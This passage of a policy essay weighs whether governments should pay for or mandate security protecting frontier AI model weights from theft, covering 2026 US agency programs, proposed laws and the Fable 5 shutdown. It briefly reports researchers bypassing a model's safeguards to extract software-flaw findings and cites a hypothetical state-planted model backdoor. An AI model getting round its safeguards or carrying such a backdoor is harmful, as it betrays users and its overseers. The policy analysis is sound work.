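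The AI sector's lead agency would offer security services designed for developers. The Cipher Brief article proposes modeling these services on an Energy Department program that shares information about cyber threats with power companies. It also recommends that the government encourage an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies in an industry warn each other about attacks. Designation would not itself provide funding, but it would give developers an agency to contact and a stronger claim to services that CISA already provides to critical infrastructure.

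The Trump administration included an AI-ISAC in its July 2025 plan, but Mitch and colleagues would first ask the labs what information they need and whether an existing organization can provide it, since a new one might go unused. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for another new body, an AI threat fusion center.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, which also published Nevo's plan, released *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend more active help against spies. They want the FBI, NSA and CIA to jointly track foreign espionage against AI companies and improve the companies' counterintelligence. The agencies would help developers monitor their software, limit what each employee can see, and watch their premises. They would also run operations to track and mislead the spies, including any AI agents. The president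 would order all this in a classified memorandum.

Deceiving spies is perhaps the best example of something developers can't simply buy. A company can leave fake files on its own network, but it can't lawfully break into a foreign agency's computers to see who believed them. Fist and colleagues would combine government services with direct funding. They would let CAISI sign contracts with developers to support security and research, including subsidized computing power for teams that work on AI alignment.

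### What American agencies provide now

By late 2026 American developers had a lot of contact with the government, but much of it was about what their models could do. CAISI, the government's main point of contact for the AI industry, had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Officials can learn from these tests which models would be most dangerous if stolen, but the tests don't make the weights any harder to steal.

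The NSA has a center for AI security that gives defense contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests, which are attempts to break into their systems. In October, the NSA and several other agencies published advice on AI incidents (NSA 2026). The advice came out under new official names, with the NSA's center now called the Super Intelligence Security Center and CAISI now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The FBI's best-documented contribution this fall was helping to issue the September warning about distillation, a document any company could read.

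More help may be coming or already in place. Trump's June memorandum gave agencies until October 3 to form security partnerships with willing developers through the NSA's center. It allows technical support similar to what defense contractors receive. As of early December, the agencies don't appear to have announced which developers joined or what support they get. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of services would help an attacker, but secrecy also makes it hard for Congress and the public to judge whether the partnerships work.

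Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, in which agencies can examine a new model for 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order also called for a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. It also warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many models. A government that collects those details to help developers will also have to protect them.

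The agencies want something in return, much as Buchanan and Collins proposed. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December, an article about the alarm over AI and encryption compared the situation to a secret regulatory regime (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Developers who hesitate to let government hackers into their networks may see this as a good reason for caution.

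The government has withdrawn some of its protection. The administration disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments had used against technology theft, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The Times also found that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that the spies came from Russia and the Persian Gulf as well as China.

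Developers are already buying some of the expertise they lack. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to defend against state espionage. This weakens the claim that money can't buy what the state knows, because a former officer brings years of experience. But former officers can't bring classified files, and they lose access to new intelligence when they leave. Each hire may also leave the government with one fewer expert to lend.

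### Britain and China

Britain has good reason to care about lab security, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the clearest public evidence of its cooperation with labs concerns access to models. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Anthropic's Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That access helps Britain understand a powerful model. British agencies may well also help Anthropic or DeepMind protect their weights in private, but the access is not evidence that they do.

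China reportedly gives its technology companies much more support. Buchanan and Collins write that Beijing has provided extensive policy and security support in exchange for the companies' help with military and intelligence work, and that in the past this has included defense services and industrial secrets stolen from American businesses. Both are former American officials who want Washington to do more, and their claim is difficult to check from outside China. If they are right, a Chinese developer can receive stolen secrets as well as protection from spies. American intelligence agencies have long said that they don't steal trade secrets for companies, so even a generous American program would offer only protection.

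## The view that developers should pay for their own security

Opponents of subsidies think a company that builds a dangerous model for profit should pay to protect it from theft, much as a chemical company pays for the fence around its plant. The government would set security standards and punish companies that fall short. This position is easier to find in draft laws than in essays. The main federal bill on frontier AI, for example, gives developers security duties but no money to carry them out.

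### Who creates the danger

The reasoning is similar to the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, which makes a factory pay for the damage it does to a river. Part of the argument is about fairness, since a developer's shareholders collect the profits from a model and so have a weak claim to money from taxpayers, who don't share those profits. Incentives also matter, because if the government pays to guard a model, the developer bears only part of the model's cost. It will tend to keep more copies, in more places, than it would if it paid for every guard and isolated server itself.

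Congress has just applied this principle to another cost of AI. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which became law in early December 2026, tells federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one of the law's sponsors expects data centers to contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. But at almost the same time, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access or communications. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) cites an analysis by the environmental group Earthjustice that the exemption could cover cloud and AI services. A similar exemption could greatly weaken a law that makes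 developers pay for security.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a stolen model does harm only after a spy or a criminal has attacked the developer, whereas a factory does its own polluting. Governments also normally defend their citizens against foreign states without charging them individually. Opponents of subsidy can reply that the developer chose to make something spies want, and that shop owners buy their own locks even though the state pays for the army. This reply is convincing when the harm comes from what the model can do, such as helping a criminal shut down a hospital, but less so when the loss is the country's lead in AI. The public benefits from the lead that developers created, so if it wants to keep that lead, it has some reason to help pay for security.

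### Whether developers can afford it

Nevo expects the SL5 sprint to cost tens of billions of dollars. In November 2026 Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

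Suppose the sprint costs $30 billion, an invented figure within Nevo's range. That is 37 percent of what Anthropic raised, or about 7 percent of the four companies' capital spending in one year. If five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $6 billion, probably over several years.

These comparisons make the cost look a little easier to bear than it is. Money from investors isn't profit, and Anthropic's shareholders presumably expect most of it to go into computing power and growth. The $410 billion also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. But part of Nevo's estimate is probably for computing equipment that developers would buy anyway. The largest developers can probably afford SL5 if anyone can work out how to build it, though smaller ones may not be able to.

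Mitch and colleagues agree that many frontier developers have the money and technical skill to protect themselves. But they doubt that competing companies will choose to, and cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security at labs that didn't want to slow down. On this view, a rich company that underspends on security needs a law rather than a subsidy.

### RAND's plan for a legal duty

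The RAND team outlines such a law in a hypothetical regime called SAFE-AI. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator within the Commerce Department. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would sort developers into tiers by how much computation they used to train their models. Computation is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

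| Tier | Training computation | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs | Plan defenses against state attackers, undergo regular audits and government penetration tests, report continuously |
| Medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOPs | Plan how to meet a basic set of controls, undergo yearly audits |
| Low risk | Less than 10²³ FLOPs | Register its models, meet the basic controls, certify its own compliance |

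The regulator would spell out the basic controls, roughly those of SL3. For the top tier, it would also set outcomes, such as preventing a capable state from copying or altering the weights, and let each developer choose how to achieve them. Mitch and colleagues aim these outcomes at SL3 and SL4, so their mandate would not cover SL5, the level for which Nevo wants public money.

A developer that trained a top-tier model would register it, look for weaknesses in its systems, staff practices and suppliers, and submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit, interview engineers and executives, and compare the plan with what they saw. Hackers from the NSA or CISA would attack the developer's systems. The developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and summarize smaller ones every quarter. The law would protect employees who reported violations.

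If inspectors found a gap, the developer would first get a deadline to fix it, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. The regulator would fine the developer only if it missed the deadline. Fines might range from $100,000 for poor documentation to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. Fines for systemic failures would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day. The regulator could also publish the developer's name or stop it from training and releasing models.

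Fines alone might not be enough to make developers comply. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue (again an invented figure), the cap would be $400 million, which the daily fines would reach in 78 days. After that, the developer would face no further fines and could save money by ignoring a rule that required an expensive control. The power to stop training is probably the more serious threat, since a developer that couldn't train for a few months could lose its place among the leaders.

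A regulator also has to be willing to use its powers. In the older industries the RAND team studied, such as nuclear power and chemicals, regulators seldom imposed harsh penalties and usually gave companies time to correct problems. This can work well if inspectors know what to look for. But the team worries that the government may lack the expertise to regulate AI, and that companies may do the minimum to complete a checklist. Taxpayers would pay for the inspectors and government hackers unless Congress charged developers for them, so even a strict mandate could give developers some free help.

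### Certification by the industry

Under a second RAND plan, developers would also police each other by forming a Frontier AI Security Standards Organization and writing common rules for its members. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to obey the rules. Each member would register its models, assess its own security and undergo an audit by an accredited outside firm. A committee would then decide whether to certify the company and would list the result in a public registry. A neutral panel would settle disputes.

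Engineers from the labs know which measures give the most protection for the money, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The weakness is enforcement, because if a member refuses to fix a problem, the organization can withdraw its certificate and publish the reason, but the company can keep training models. The North American electricity and payment card industries also have security rules that industry bodies helped write. RAND found that enforcement in both still depends on powers authorized by government, which the AI industry doesn't have.

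Mitch and colleagues compare these two plans with two weaker forms of government involvement: authorization for federal use, which would bind only companies that sell to the government, and self-regulation with voluntary help.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
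| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary help | Low | Low | Low |

These grades are judgments based on other industries and expert opinion. They support the claim that a mandate would protect weights better than voluntary measures would. They are less useful for deciding between a mandate and a subsidy, because none of the four approaches gives developers public money to meet a standard.

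### What the law requires so far

The bill in Congress closest to SAFE-AI is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in July. Its main duties apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. Security spending counts toward the $1 billion. These developers would have to publish and follow a risk framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or changes. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and developers would pay outside auditors to check compliance every year.

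Developers would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model or allow it only with specified security measures.

The bill sets no target such as SL3 or SL4, so its effect on security would depend heavily on the minimum requirements, which might be modest. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A theft that only helped a Chinese company catch up might not count as a catastrophic risk, although the developer would still have to report it.

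The bill may also miss some dangerous models as training methods improve. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the Commerce official could raise this threshold but not lower it. Better methods will let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, and some of those models could fall below the threshold.

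The bill offers developers no money for compliance. It would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running a register of their names and owners.

The prospects of HB9925 are uncertain. The House sent it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). An earlier draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also called for a report on the security of weights and data centers, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to its audits and data-sharing rules. The White House has so far kept to a voluntary approach, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*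 (2026).

States and other governments have moved faster. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all require security measures such as protecting model weights from unauthorized access. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. None of these laws appears to provide money for compliance.

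### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers could let developers choose their own security measures and make them pay for any harm that results from poor security. Under the law of negligence, victims can sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes express the test as a formula: skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

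Suppose a $50 million measure would lower the yearly chance of a theft that causes $5 billion in damage by two percentage points. It would prevent $100 million in expected damage (0.02 × $5 billion), so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. A company that expected to pay for such damage would have a reason to buy the measure before an inspector required it, and its engineers could look for something cheaper that worked as well.

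Senate negotiators have considered a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, the kind of obligation that negligence suits depend on (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws in place but protect licensed safety assessors from nearly all lawsuits, so victims would usually have to sue the developer.

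Such a suit would be hard to win after a theft by a foreign state. The victims would have to find out that the attacker used a stolen model, prove that better security would have prevented the theft, and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime. Many would fail at the first step, since most top-level state attacks stay secret. Lawsuits also can't cover the loss of a national lead in AI, because nobody can sue for it.

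Insurance could make liability affect developers before anyone sues, because they would pay a yearly premium to cover the risk. An insurer can inspect a developer's defenses and charge less for better ones, acting as a kind of private regulator. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there is no well-documented case of a state stealing model weights. Cyber insurance policies also often exclude damage from war and some state-backed attacks. Liability and insurance are therefore likely to do more against criminals and dishonest employees than against foreign intelligence services.

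### What a mandate can't do alone

Developers can't buy classified intelligence or the legal power to search government databases. That is a good reason for governments to be involved, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Agencies could charge for their time, much as the FRONTIER Act would charge for registration.

Developers also can't comply with a mandate for equipment that doesn't exist. If Congress had ordered them to reach SL5 in 2024, when RAND judged it impossible, all of them would have broken the law. Lawmakers can sometimes force an industry to invent what it needs. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts in car emissions that manufacturers didn't yet know how to achieve, and they responded with catalytic converters, although they met the full standards years late. Security is harder to force this way because no test can prove that a determined state will fail to get in, whereas an inspector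 can measure a car's exhaust. If the government paid for the missing research, as in Nevo's plan, developers would still pay for their own guards and servers.

The cost of a mandate may also help foreign rivals. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers while Chinese developers face weaker standards. An international agreement would remove this disadvantage, but Fist and colleagues consider the technology for checking compliance immature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

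A subsidy would cover the expense of security, but a limit on outgoing data would still slow researchers. That delay can help rivals, but so can weak security. Suppose that a theft would erase the American lead of about seven months and that a security rule would delay American developers by one month. On average, the rule would save more of the lead than it lost if it lowered the chance of theft by more than about 14 percentage points. Basic controls on what employees can copy might well achieve that. It is much harder to say whether SL5 would, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about defenses at that level.

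## The view that state protection would become state control

Inspectors, vetting officers and government guards need access to a developer's buildings, staff or computers. Some critics of state protection worry more about what officials could do with that access than about who pays for the protection.

Suppose a developer moves its newest model into a government-owned data center. Government guards control entry, so officials can keep out an engineer or an outside auditor. Staff need security clearances, so officials also decide who may work on the model, and American courts seldom overrule clearance denials. After a year or two, the developer has no equally secure site of its own. If the White House then asks it to delay a release, drop a limit on military use or change how the model answers political questions, the developer has to consider that refusing could mean losing access to the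 data center.

The government's leverage over a developer depends on how much the developer would lose by refusing. Suppose officials want a change that would cost the developer $1 billion in sales (the figures here are invented). If officials can only threaten to cancel a $300 million contract, the developer will probably refuse. If they can close the only building secure enough for a model that earns $10 billion a year, and a replacement would take a year to build, the developer will probably agree. Officials would have this leverage even if the people who planned the building never intended it.

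The worry about state control combines four fears. Officials might put political pressure on developers. Secrecy might stop researchers and the public from learning what models can do and how the government treats them. Rules on clearances and exports might make developers lose foreign staff and customers. One government might gain too much power over its own citizens and other countries. A remedy for one fear may do nothing for another. For example, publishing the rules would reduce secrecy, but it wouldn't help a foreign engineer whom the rules exclude.

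### The Pentagon's terms of use

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what happened next. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days.

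Hegseth's legal power came from a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Hegseth also announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. A ban that broad would have cost Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

Anthropic went to court, and one federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. But in September an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

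The dispute is good evidence for the fear of political pressure, since the government punished a company for refusing to drop two limits on the use of its product. But the Pentagon's position is not unreasonable, because commanders who build a model into military systems don't want the supplier to decide which lawful operations they can use it for.

Public money mattered here because the Pentagon was a customer and wanted to set the terms of its purchases, but it was buying AI services, not paying to secure a lab. Anthropic could probably refuse because it had many other customers. The government also found it hard to do without the company. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newest model anyway.

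### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic turned both versions off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

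The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30.

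Commerce had used export law, which lets it tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, finds the legal basis for the June letter novel and uncertain. Users abroad receive answers to their questions but never get the weights or the source code, so it is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. The legal basis is stronger for engineers inside a lab, because giving a foreign national access to the weights probably does count as releasing technology, according to the same essay. The government can therefore already restrict many of the people whom a secure facility would have to vet.

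The shutdown is the year's best evidence for the fear about foreign staff and customers. But a clearance rule could be stricter on staff than the June order was. The export rules that Commerce cited don't treat permanent residents as foreign, so a researcher from India with a green card could have kept working. A rule requiring full security clearance would exclude that researcher, because full clearance requires citizenship.

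The effect on sales is harder to judge. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. That is plausible, since a foreign bank or hospital may hesitate to rely on a product that the US government can shut off with a single letter. But an 18-day shutdown provides little evidence of how many customers would leave for good.

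Some observers also suspected a political motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. Rasser notes that a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei a liar. The motive is unclear, partly because the letter didn't explain the government's specific concern.

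Public money for security played no part in the shutdown. Afterward, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The company describes this partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation.

### A voluntary program with a secret threshold

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review of new models. Under the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the program works in three steps:

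1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."
3. The developer of a covered model chooses whether to let the government examine it before release.

The order rules out any mandatory license for new models. It also offers developers no money to protect their weights. Its closest provision to such funding is an instruction to look for existing federal grants that could go to applicants working on AI tools for finding software flaws.

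Developers can decline the third step but not the second. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA would decide through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) argues that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

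The program's first months made it harder to believe that participation was voluntary. On June 26, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released them broadly in July, after the administration approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the White House. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the program as involuntary licensing in practice. Even the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

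A developer that ignored such a request would not clearly break any law, but it would risk an export control letter that could force it to take its product offline the same day. So for the most capable models, the critics' description seems largely right.

The fear of secrecy also has strong support. The administration finished the detailed framework for its reviews by early August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners with early access. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) had written about reports that CAISI had orders to stop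 publishing its findings.

Some of this secrecy is defensible, because publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help someone train a better hacking model. But the government could say who makes each decision, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal, and doing so would not help an attacker much.

### The NSA, access and cryptography

The NSA has said it wants access to all AI models. According to DiMolfetta, this could mean use through a service the developer controls, a copy in a government computer system, or access for security testing. A developer that controls the service can cut the agency off. A copy on government computers reduces the developer's control and gives thieves another target. The agency hasn't said which companies have agreed to which kind of access.

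Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June shutdown because of another department's order. This gives officials a reason to want their own copies instead of relying on access through a company. If they had those copies, the fear that one government could gain too much power would be more serious.

The agency's interest in cryptography has led to a different kind of pressure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported these weaknesses to the government themselves, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. A day later, VandeHei reported in Axios that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause such work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

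The pauses seem to have started earlier. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November, based on anonymous sources. It also describes possible further rules under which AI company staff might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA might see important findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

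Government funding doesn't appear to have played a part, and no report identifies a law that the companies would have broken by continuing. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, though the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role and called encryption a special case because of its importance to national security. The companies may therefore have cooperated because they agreed, because they feared a repeat of what happened in June, or both.

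One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work if the government classified it. Reuters also reported that the pause has delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies would remain free to do the research.

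VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without announcing it, and considers this approach smart and proactive. It may well be right, since ignoring a new threat to encryption would be negligent. But outsiders can't tell whether officials had good reasons to stop those models, and a developer that depends on official goodwill has little incentive to tell the public.

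### Would refusing the money keep the state out?

| Event in 2026 | Power the government used | Role of public money |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | A law on the security of government purchases | The Pentagon was a customer, but it paid for AI services, not for securing the lab |
| June shutdown | Export controls | None; Anthropic later promised the government staff and computing power |
| Model testing program | An executive order, with voluntary access to models | No payment to developers for protecting weights |
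| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request made during the shutdown | None known |
| Cryptography pause | A request | None known |

These cases support a strong reply to the state-control argument. Officials delayed one model, took another offline and apparently halted a line of research without first paying to secure any lab. A developer that turns down public help may still face the same control, with weaker protection against spies.

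The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has repeatedly renewed. It lets a president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets officials support production with purchases and loans, and demand information from an industry. President Biden used that last authority in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs and on how they protected the resulting weights. Trump revoked the order in 2025. It is unclear whether courts would let a president use the act to make a developer hand over its weights or remove a limit on how customers use a model.

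Refusing help could also lead to more state control later. If a foreign service stole a frontier model from a poorly defended company, Congress and the White House would face strong pressure to take over security at every other lab. They would probably do less to protect developers' independence in an emergency than in a negotiated program.

No government was paying for SL5 at a frontier lab in 2026, so such a subsidy could not have played a part in any of these events. The cases are therefore good evidence that the state can control developers without funding their security, but weak evidence about how much more control it would gain by funding it.

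If the state had custody of a lab's building, it could gain further control that is harder to see and challenge. In June, the Commerce Department had to put its demand in writing. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, Anthropic objected publicly, and an Anthropic customer sued within two weeks. A site manager who delays an engineer's badge or moves a training run to next month leaves much less for a court or newspaper to examine.

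The risk of state control therefore depends more on the form of help than on whether it is free. A developer can read a threat report without taking on any obligation, and it can keep using a security tool that came from public research even if it later quarrels with the White House. Regular government test attacks show officials more of the developer's weaknesses. A clearance requirement lets them influence hiring, and a government-owned site would let them stop work. The state-control argument is thus a serious objection to the last stage of Nevo's plan, unless contracts can limit what officials do there, but a fairly weak objection to most of the rest.

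### The case for more public control

Some people see public control as a reason to support state involvement because they think AI is becoming too powerful to leave to a few unelected executives. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50 percent of the stock of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, with voting shares that would give it power over their decisions. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* raises the same concern about concentrated power in the industry but disagrees with his remedy.

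Public ownership would partly address the complaint that taxpayers would be protecting profits they don't share. If the state owned half a developer, it would receive half the financial benefit of better security. But owning a stake wouldn't by itself make the weights safer, and it would give officials another way to press the company for political favors.

The idea of public stakes has support outside the left. Trump said in June that he and Sanders weren't far apart on some economic questions, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* treats as sympathy for such stakes. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned against nationalization and called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). R Street Institute's *The United States must reject government control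 of artificial intelligence* opposes both outright ownership, or "hard" nationalization, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes, because it sees both as threats to competition.

A different proposal would make government ownership a last resort. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggested turning the two companies into democratically controlled national labs if investors abandoned them. Anthropic's record share sale in November made that look unlikely for now.

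The most ambitious version of state protection is a single government-led project to build the most advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. A single project would be easier to secure, because guards would protect one organization instead of several and fewer copies of the weights would exist. Researchers would have no American competitors, so they could more easily accept the delays that SL5 causes. Elected officials would also answer to voters for how the country used the technology.

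But a single project would also concentrate the risk. One successful spy could learn everything, and outsiders could not compare the project's safety or claims with those of a rival American lab. If such a project had existed in February, no separate company could have refused the Pentagon's terms. Supporters can fairly reply that Congress, not a private company, should decide whether the military may use AI for surveillance, but their case depends on Congress and the courts supervising the project. In 2026, the White House set up its testing program by executive order and kept the details from the public, which is a reason to doubt that public control would be democratic.

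Many critics of the June shutdown still accept that officials need some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants that power to be governed by a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. Rasser proposes a new agency with its own legal authority and safeguards against political capture. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, instead expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

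Foreigners have a further reason to worry, because even a well-supervised American project would give them no vote. Such a project might also encourage China to build its own. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that whether each government takes total control will depend on how it perceives the risks and on whether AI suddenly advances. If so, a government would probably nationalize during a scare, when it would have little time to design limits on its own power.

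## Do developers spend too little on preventing theft?

Proposals for subsidies assume that developers, left alone, will spend less on security than the public would want. In the SL5 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo attributes this to pressure from rivals and to externalities, meaning harm that falls on outsiders. Nevo's example is a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits until the war starts, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

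The White House Council of Economic Advisers made a similar argument about cybersecurity in general in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). It thought externalities might lead to "rational underinvestment" by companies, meaning that a company can spend less than is best for the public without misjudging its own interests.

### What a company should spend for its own sake

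Economists often analyze security budgets with a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It starts with three numbers:

- λ, the money the company loses if someone breaches its defenses
- t, the probability that someone attacks
- v, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security

The company's expected loss is v × t × λ. If it spends z on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, and that no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe. The company should choose the z that minimizes its total expected cost, z + S(z, v) × t × λ. This means it should stop spending when another dollar of security would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

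For two broad families of functions relating security spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss, and usually well below that. A company with an expected loss of $5 billion should therefore spend at most about $1.8 billion. So a developer whose security budget is a small fraction of what it could lose isn't necessarily careless.

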